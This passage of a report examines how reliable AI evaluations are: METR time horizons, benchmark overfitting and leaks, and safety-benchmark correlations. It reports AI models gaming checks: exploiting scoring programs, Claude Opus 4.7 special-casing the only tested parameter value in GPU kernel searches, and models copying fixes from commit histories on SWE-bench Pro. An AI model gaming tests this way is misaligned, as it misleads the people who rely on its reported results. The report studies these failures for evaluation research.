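An evaluator can solve part of this problem by running the new task on several models first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how many models this takes on 23 benchmarks, each with scores from at least 30 models. With scores from five models on the target benchmark, the median error in predicting other models' scores was 5.83 points. It fell to 4.96 with ten models and 4.69 with twenty, so going from five to ten helped more than going from ten to twenty. These were popular benchmarks of familiar kinds, and a new kind of task could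 easily need more models.

A shared factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how changing one model affects its scores. If a developer trains a model specifically for one of the five benchmarks that an evaluator uses as predictors, the higher score will raise the predictions for all the other benchmarks, even if the training improved nothing else. Such improvements can be narrow, as when LIMR's ten-point gain on the 2024 mathematics examination disappeared on the 2025 edition.

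## How far can a fitted time horizon be trusted?

Benchmark scores rank AI models, but they don't show how large a job each model could do. A *time horizon* measures this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known estimates, and forecasters extrapolate its trend. The upward trend holds up well under reanalysis, but the horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain because few of METR's tasks are long enough for those models to fail.

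### From human hours to a trend line

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from a second to 30 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

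An AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR tunes the software around the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, so this tuning can't overfit the main set.

Next, METR fits a success curve to the AI model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the AI model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.8, the AI model would complete 64 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), would be only 21 minutes.

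Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading AI models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight trend line through them. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

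### The success curve and the trend line fail differently

A success curve is fitted across tasks, while the trend line is fitted across AI models. The success curves don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the horizons.

An error in the human times can therefore distort the fitted horizons without changing the slope of the trend line fitted to them. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the longest times were too long, the error would mostly lengthen the horizons of recent AI models, and the trend line would be too steep.

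ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

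A stable doubling time for past AI models doesn't show how long the doubling will continue. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of AI models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejects a trend that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. But it points out that the early part of such a trend looks exponential, so past horizons could fit an exponential closely even if growth were about to slow.

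### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The fit needs tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point to locate it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the human completion times are more often guesses for the longest tasks.

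METR estimates the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the Opus interval covers about 15 months of progress and the Mythos interval about 11.

METR calculates these intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts. The intervals therefore reflect chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not uncertainty from the choice of curve or errors in the human times.

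Intervals this wide also make it hard to check a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The Mythos interval contains that whole range and is compatible with both 9 and 50 hours, so it can hardly confirm or refute her forecast.

The range of task lengths where the suite has few tasks has shifted as AI models improved. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the older suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered at the time. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model completed about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours. It completed none of those between two and four hours.

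### How analysis choices change a 12-hour estimate

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a penalty on large values of β. As in ridge regression, the penalty shrank the fitted value towards zero, which flattened the curve. A strong AI model succeeds on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent.

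METR (2026) then examined other choices in a note on its modelling assumptions. One test replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter to allow for them. With the failures removed, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent sooner. A 12-hour horizon thus depends partly on how an AI model does on tasks that take a few minutes.

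| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One β shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The row for private tasks leaves out 34 tasks that METR has published in some form. Without these tasks, most AI models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent. Nearly all of this drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of attempts, compared with 0 to 50 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Leaked answers could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks,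 and simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 really is good at this kind of task, and that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon.

The human times are quite noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, for the same reason that the best of ten noisy scores is probably too high. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent in the horizons of the leading AI models.

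METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Most of METR's own alternatives lower the estimate, however, so the direction of the total error is unclear.

The scoring involves judgement too. METR looks for runs in which an AI model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them. The horizon can change depending on whether such a run is counted as a success, counted as a failure or left out. METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol under different treatments of cheating. Because there are so few long tasks, the scoring of one or two of them can change the horizon a great deal.

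### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and the spline f converts human time into difficulty. All the AI models share f and β. A second version uses item response theory, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and tasks from one family can resemble each other.

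In both versions, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by cross-validation, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time, and scored the predictions on 12 measures. One was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Both spline versions scored better than the best logistic version on all 12. That logistic version used a single β for all AI models. On 11 of the 12 measures, it scored better than METR's usual fit, which uses a separate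 β for each model. METR had also found that a shared β predicted better in its own cross-validation.

Estimating a separate slope for every AI model apparently adds more noise than information. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate curve to each AI model, and these did no better than the logistic. Sharing one curve across 26 AI models provides far more data for estimating its shape.

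Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. Most of the score differences for individual AI models were too uncertain to count as improvements on their own. For the strongest AI models, the spline and logistic curves nearly coincide, so better curve fitting barely changes the estimates that people argue about most.

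The cross-validation tested new task families, but only at task lengths that the suite already covers. A claim about 50-hour tasks would need a harder test, such as holding out all tasks longer than a few hours and predicting the results on them from the shorter tasks.

### One curve, several mechanisms

Some analysts also use the success curve to infer how AI models fail. The *hazard* is the risk of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, an AI model's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025. In 2026 he concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, because success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict.

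Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard never changes within any task. Suppose an AI model has a 50 percent chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task, and a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of another. With equal numbers of both kinds, it completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 53 percent of two-hour tasks. An analyst who ignored the difference between the two kinds would calculate a 30 percent risk of failure in the first hour, 24 percent in the second, and only about 10 percent in the ninth.

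*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If β is below 1, a falling, a constant and a rising hazard can all produce the same success curve, given a suitable mix of task difficulties, so more data on that curve cannot distinguish them. For METR's curves, β is below 1 when the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, so all three kinds of hazard remain possible.

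Repeated runs of the same task can help. In Zhao's main model, the hazard changes with a power of time that depends on a parameter k. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed then equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. On the earlier curve with a β of 0.8, for tasks on which a single run succeeds half the time, two runs would both succeed 33 percent of the time if k were 0.8, 36 percent if it were 1, and 43 percent if it were 2.

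In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao applied the formula to two releases of METR's data and found no AI model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results pointed to k above 1 for all five leading AI models. In the newer release, they did so for nine of the ten leading AI models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

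These results assume that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Interpreting k as a hazard also requires assuming that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task continued for two more hours. METR's data can't be used to check this because they contain no task at two lengths. A k above 1 could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

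Another set of problems shows the same ambiguity. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both METR's logistic curve and a constant-hazard curve to AI results on 50 mathematical programming problems. The constant-hazard curve had a median R² of 0.92, but this is weak evidence for a constant hazard because they first grouped the results into bins, which removes much of the noise and tends to raise R².

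### What longer tasks would test

METR (2026), a post by one of the original paper's main authors, warns against reading too much into time horizons and says that many people overstate their precision. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI model can work alone for eight hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project, and an experienced employee might be much quicker. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs, and the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

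OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal data that in October the company's agents, working on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. This puts their 50 percent time horizon at a few hours at most. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extending METR's trend greatly overstates what AI models can do in real research. OpenAI's and METR's figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's human times are estimates and the AI models and tasks differ. The gap could also come from messier tasks rather than from overfitting.

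METR has tested its time horizons on an enlarged suite once before, when it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This is encouraging, but 155 of the tasks were in both suites, so only 73 were new.

METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially while AI models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

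Longer tasks that an AI model fails would give its horizon an upper limit. They would also test whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will, and if difficulty levelled off again beyond 30 hours, horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement. The strictest test would be to fix the existing success curves, use them to predict how current AI models will do on the new tasks, and only then run the tasks. Refitting the curves to all the tasks would give a better estimate, but the new tasks would no longer be held-out cases.

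## Do systems selected on a benchmark keep their scores on new tasks?

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of an AI system while they build it, so a finished system has usually been selected many times on the same test. Systems selected on tests with thousands of items have mostly kept their lead on new items, but gains on tests with only a few cases disappear much more often. Several well-known drops in score also have other causes, chiefly harder items, leaked answers and faulty tests, and few studies can fully separate the effects of these from the effects of selection.

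### How a test leaks through its scores

Suppose a developer is improving a customer-service agent using a test of 100 tasks. The tasks never enter the training data, and the developer never reads them. The developer makes a change, runs the test, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats.

One change adds 10 points to the agent's score on every refund task and takes 10 points off every delivery task. Customers ask about both equally often, so the change makes the agent no better overall. But the test happens to contain seven refund tasks and three delivery tasks, so the average score rises by 4 points and the developer keeps the change. With three refund tasks and seven delivery tasks, the developer could have kept the opposite change. The score rose only because refund tasks are more common in the test, and the agent now suits that mix.

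Suppose customers bring 20 kinds of task equally often. After ten such choices, one for each pair of kinds, the score will have risen by about 2.5 points on average without any real improvement. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves more generally that the possible inflation after k comparisons on N test cases grows in proportion to √(k/N). Making four times as many comparisons can double the inflation, and using four times as many test cases halves it. A developer who sees a separate score for every task learns far more per round than one who sees only whether the total went up.

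*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, and it proposes an algorithm that limits what each score reveals.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10, rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, another heavily reused image-recognition benchmark. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

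Recht and colleagues divided each drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test, a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance in the choice of new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. The other two parts cannot be separated for a single model, so they compared many. The newest models lost fewer points than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning on the old test.

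Measuring the drop in percentage points makes the best models look slightly too good, because a model at 98 percent makes so few errors that even a large relative increase is only a few points. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the weakest model's didn't quite double. But harder images alone would also produce this pattern. The last column shows the predicted accuracy if image difficulty follows a bell curve and every new image is harder by 0.45 standard deviations.

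| CIFAR-10 model | Original test | New test | Predicted from harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

The same increase in difficulty can explain the lower scores of both the newest network and random features, a method that predates the others, which leaves little for overfitting to explain. Recht and colleagues also found that they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by testing on only the easiest of their candidate images. This comparison would not reveal an error that inflated every model's score equally, but it's hard to see why scores for methods from before the years of tuning would be inflated as much as scores for the latest ones.

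### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test because it splits each competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part as they work, and scores on the private part decide the winner. Neither part should be systematically harder, so a large gap between the scores suggests that selection caused it.

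*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, scores on the public and private test items were close across the range of submissions. Even among the top 10 percent of submissions, the differences were typically smaller than one point. Differences larger than chance would produce were more common than expected, especially among the top submissions, so contestants probably overfit the public items slightly.

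Two competitions were exceptions, with a substantial gap between public and private test scores among their top submissions. One had a public test set of 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat both as outliers, partly because scores on small tests are noisy as well as easier to overfit. An evaluator with 90 items, or with thousands of items from seven sources, should expect results more like these than like ImageNet's.

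*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the ImageNet and Kaggle results as evidence that reuse was not a serious problem in practice. More recent results in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) are less reassuring. The paper studied automated searches that choose training settings by their score on one part of the data, and compared those scores with results on a separate test set. About 40 percent of the searches showed at least some overtuning, meaning that they moved on to settings that were worse on new data than ones they had already found.

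### Why large test sets tolerated reuse

Where systems have kept their scores, large test sets are much of the reason. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 75 percent and make independent errors. The highest score among them will be about 1.4 points too high on a test of 10,000 images and about 18 points too high on a test of 50.

The classifiers' shared errors also helped limit overfitting, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* adds that a test set can be reused more when accuracy is high. The standard error of a score at 95 percent accuracy is half what it is at 75 percent, so choosing the highest score favors lucky results less. Overfitting ImageNet may therefore have become harder as classifiers grew more accurate and more alike.

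Having more possible answers also helps limit overfitting, because learning that one answer is wrong reveals less about the correct one. On a yes-or-no item, ruling out one answer reveals the correct one, while on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it leaves 999 possibilities.

Finally, Roelofs and colleagues conclude that making real progress in these competitions was easier than overfitting substantially. This may not hold for a nearly solved benchmark, where little real progress is left to make.

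### New problems for GSM8k

A language model may also have seen a test's items during training. To check for this on GSM8k, a school mathematics benchmark, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

The researchers tried to make the new problems as hard as those in GSM8k. The new problems needed about as many steps and had answers of about the same size. People trying to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had probably never seen GSM8k, each scored about the same on both sets.

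The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model dropped, while the leading models of the time hardly did. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so the drops didn't mean that the models were unable to reason.

These checks make harder items an unlikely cause, which leaves leaked problems and selection. To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (They call this a squared correlation in the abstract but treat it as the correlation itself in the analysis.) Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability, and the Llemma models had almost no drop even though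 their training data contained a few leaked problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two other ways developers could have reached high scores. They may have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8k, or released whichever checkpoint (saved version of the model) did best on it. Choosing the best checkpoint probably explains only a small part of the largest drops. GSM8k's test set has about 1,300 problems, so picking the best of 100 equally good checkpoints with 70 percent accuracy would add about 3 points if their errors were independent. Checkpoints of one model share most of their errors, so the gain would be closer to 1 point. Leaked or closely imitated problems are therefore more likely to explain an 8-point drop, although the study's data can't show how much each contributed.

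### GPU programs tuned on a few settings

Gallego's study reproduces the development loop with a language model as the developer. The model tries to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). Each time it proposes a new version, the test software compiles it, checks its answers and times it on about three settings, such as different data sizes. The model receives these results before it tries again. A new version replaces the old one only if its overall score is higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tests the final version once on a setting that wasn't used in the search.

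One search sought faster code for a step in a cryptographic proof, with a parameter d that equalled 2 in every measured setting. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path that runs only when d is 2, which it described as the benchmark case. This version won its comparison, and the search kept it. The final program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but only 0.90 times as fast when d was 3. The instructions required code that works for any setting, and nobody had asked the model to exploit the test.

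Gallego ran 65 such searches with three language models. In 53 of them, the winner was at least 5 percent faster than the original program on the measured settings. For 16 of the 53, that gain failed to carry over to the held-out setting. Here are six of the failures, with speeds relative to the original program:

| Task (language model) | Measured settings | Held-out setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
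| Proof step (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast path for d = 2 only |
| 3D Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code for measured sizes only |
| Polynomial multiplication (Opus 4.7) | 2.10 | 0.34 | New routine overloads the chip in an unmeasured mode |
| Lookup proof (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5 | Wrong answers | Wrong constant in code that the search never ran |
| Sorting into buckets (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method suits evenly spread data |
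| Wave simulation (Opus 4.7) | 1.26 | 1.00 | Original program already near the hardware limit |

In 12 of the 16 failures, the winner ran at 88 to 102 percent of the original speed on the held-out setting, so its gain disappeared but it was at most 12 percent slower than the original.

Gallego read the programs and assigned a cause to each failure. Nine winners contained code tuned to the measured settings, two gave wrong answers in parts that the search never tested, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. In the other two cases, including the wave simulation, the improvement was real but hardware limits kept it from showing. Selection can therefore explain 14 of the 16 failures.

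Leaks, by contrast, hid failures. Three task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out setting, and some models wrote special code for it. Their gains counted as successes. Gallego then removed the leaks and repeated these searches. For one task, GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Few studies in this area isolate one possible cause in this way.

The failure rate is uncertain. Sixteen of the 53 gains failed, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would be about 20 to 44 percent if the gains were independent. All 53 also come from one type of chip. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the proof-step program failed again, this time through a different shortcut, and one of the other gains didn't recur.

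Three settings are far too few for this kind of search. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing the score of a ten-round search to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 settings, even if the models were told only which version won each round. With the detailed timings they actually received, it would take about 67,000.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and turns their votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many unreleased versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

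To see how much luck alone could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the LMArena leaderboard twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest score from several submissions favors those that noise has raised.

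How much a company can gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena says the simulation's spread between versions was arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The duplicate submissions had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would start with a score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink this excess, which makes LMArena's lower figure plausible.

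Votes cast after a model's release are held-out cases, and they correct this error. Under its April 2026 leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions but marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Fresh votes can't correct for all overfitting, because they come from the same kind of users with the same kind of prompts. If a company picks the version these users like best, that version may keep its leaderboard score without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues tested a related effect by adding Arena data to a model's training. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has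 only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about scores from human voters.

### Leaked and faulty tasks in SWE-bench

OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks show how leaks and faulty tests can distort a score in opposite directions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138, or 59.4 percent. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4 percent applies only to these difficult tasks, because the engineers didn't review the other 362. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark.

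There was also evidence of leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for at least some tasks.

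These figures allow a rough estimate of how leaks and flawed tasks affected GPT-5.2's score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth about 6 points, most of which presumably came from leaked information. If those 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 may have lowered the score by up to 10 points. By comparison, Xu and colleagues estimated that selection raised the top score on this benchmark by only 0.9 points. Leaks may also have helped on ordinary tasks, which would make their total effect larger. OpenAI didn't test the models on comparable new tasks, so this estimate is a guess.

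OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a human check, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person audits the whole set and estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

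Some of the flaws raise scores. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly reject correct solutions or mislead the model. If those tasks were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score much above 75 percent, so the top score of 80.3 percent probably includes some lucky guesses or leaked answers.

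Some models looked up the answers to benchmark tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an experiment in which the code-editor company Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted internet access. The score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

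If this second-hand account is accurate, neither selection nor harder items can explain the 14-point drop, since the tasks and the model stayed the same. The score probably fell mostly because the model could no longer look up the fixes, although the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate documentation. Before the restrictions, the model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes, but its score fell by only about 16 percent of its original value. Apparently, it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, or it had memorized the fix in training.

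## Do safety findings from few models or scenarios hold up?

Safety researchers often draw conclusions from a handful of AI models, or from a few scenarios written to provoke bad behavior. In the cases below, claims that a behavior exists have mostly held up on new questions. Estimates of how common the behavior is and correlations between safety scores have been much less stable. Safety training can also overfit to the test used to develop it, although training against several tests at once has carried over to new tests.

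### What R-Judge and AgentHarm measure

A developer building an agent may choose between language models by a single safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether four agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, rewards catching unsafe records and penalizes false alarms. But a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at *specificity*, the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless.

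AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. Wang and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so a higher score indicates safer behavior. A model that refuses gets a high score, and so does one that tries to do harm and fails.

The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads.

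### A trade-off that disappeared

The rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 in an early panel of seven models but +0.02 with 18 models. Wang and colleagues read the early result as a trade-off, which was plausible because an overcautious model would refuse harmful tasks but also flag harmless records as dangerous.

The five models with the highest AgentHarm scores show how much depends on which models are in the panel:

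| AI model | AgentHarm safety | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The two Llama models and Claude-3-Haiku fit the account of overcaution, while o3-mini and Nova-Lite contradict it. A small panel could easily include the first three and leave out the other two.

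Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. That is almost exactly what chance would produce, because two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate this strongly about 27 percent of the time, and reach 0.64 about 14 percent of the time. A trade-off could turn up by luck even more easily than these figures suggest, since the audit had several benchmarks and scoring rules to compare.

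Wang and colleagues had scores for only seven models, and more test items would not have prevented the mistake. When they split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves gave very similar scores, with a reliability of at least 0.96 for both AgentHarm and R-Judge after adjusting for test length. Each model's scores were therefore already quite precise.

A panel of eighteen is also small. By the usual formula, the 95 percent confidence interval around +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39. The larger panel makes a strong trade-off unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

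### From nine models to forty

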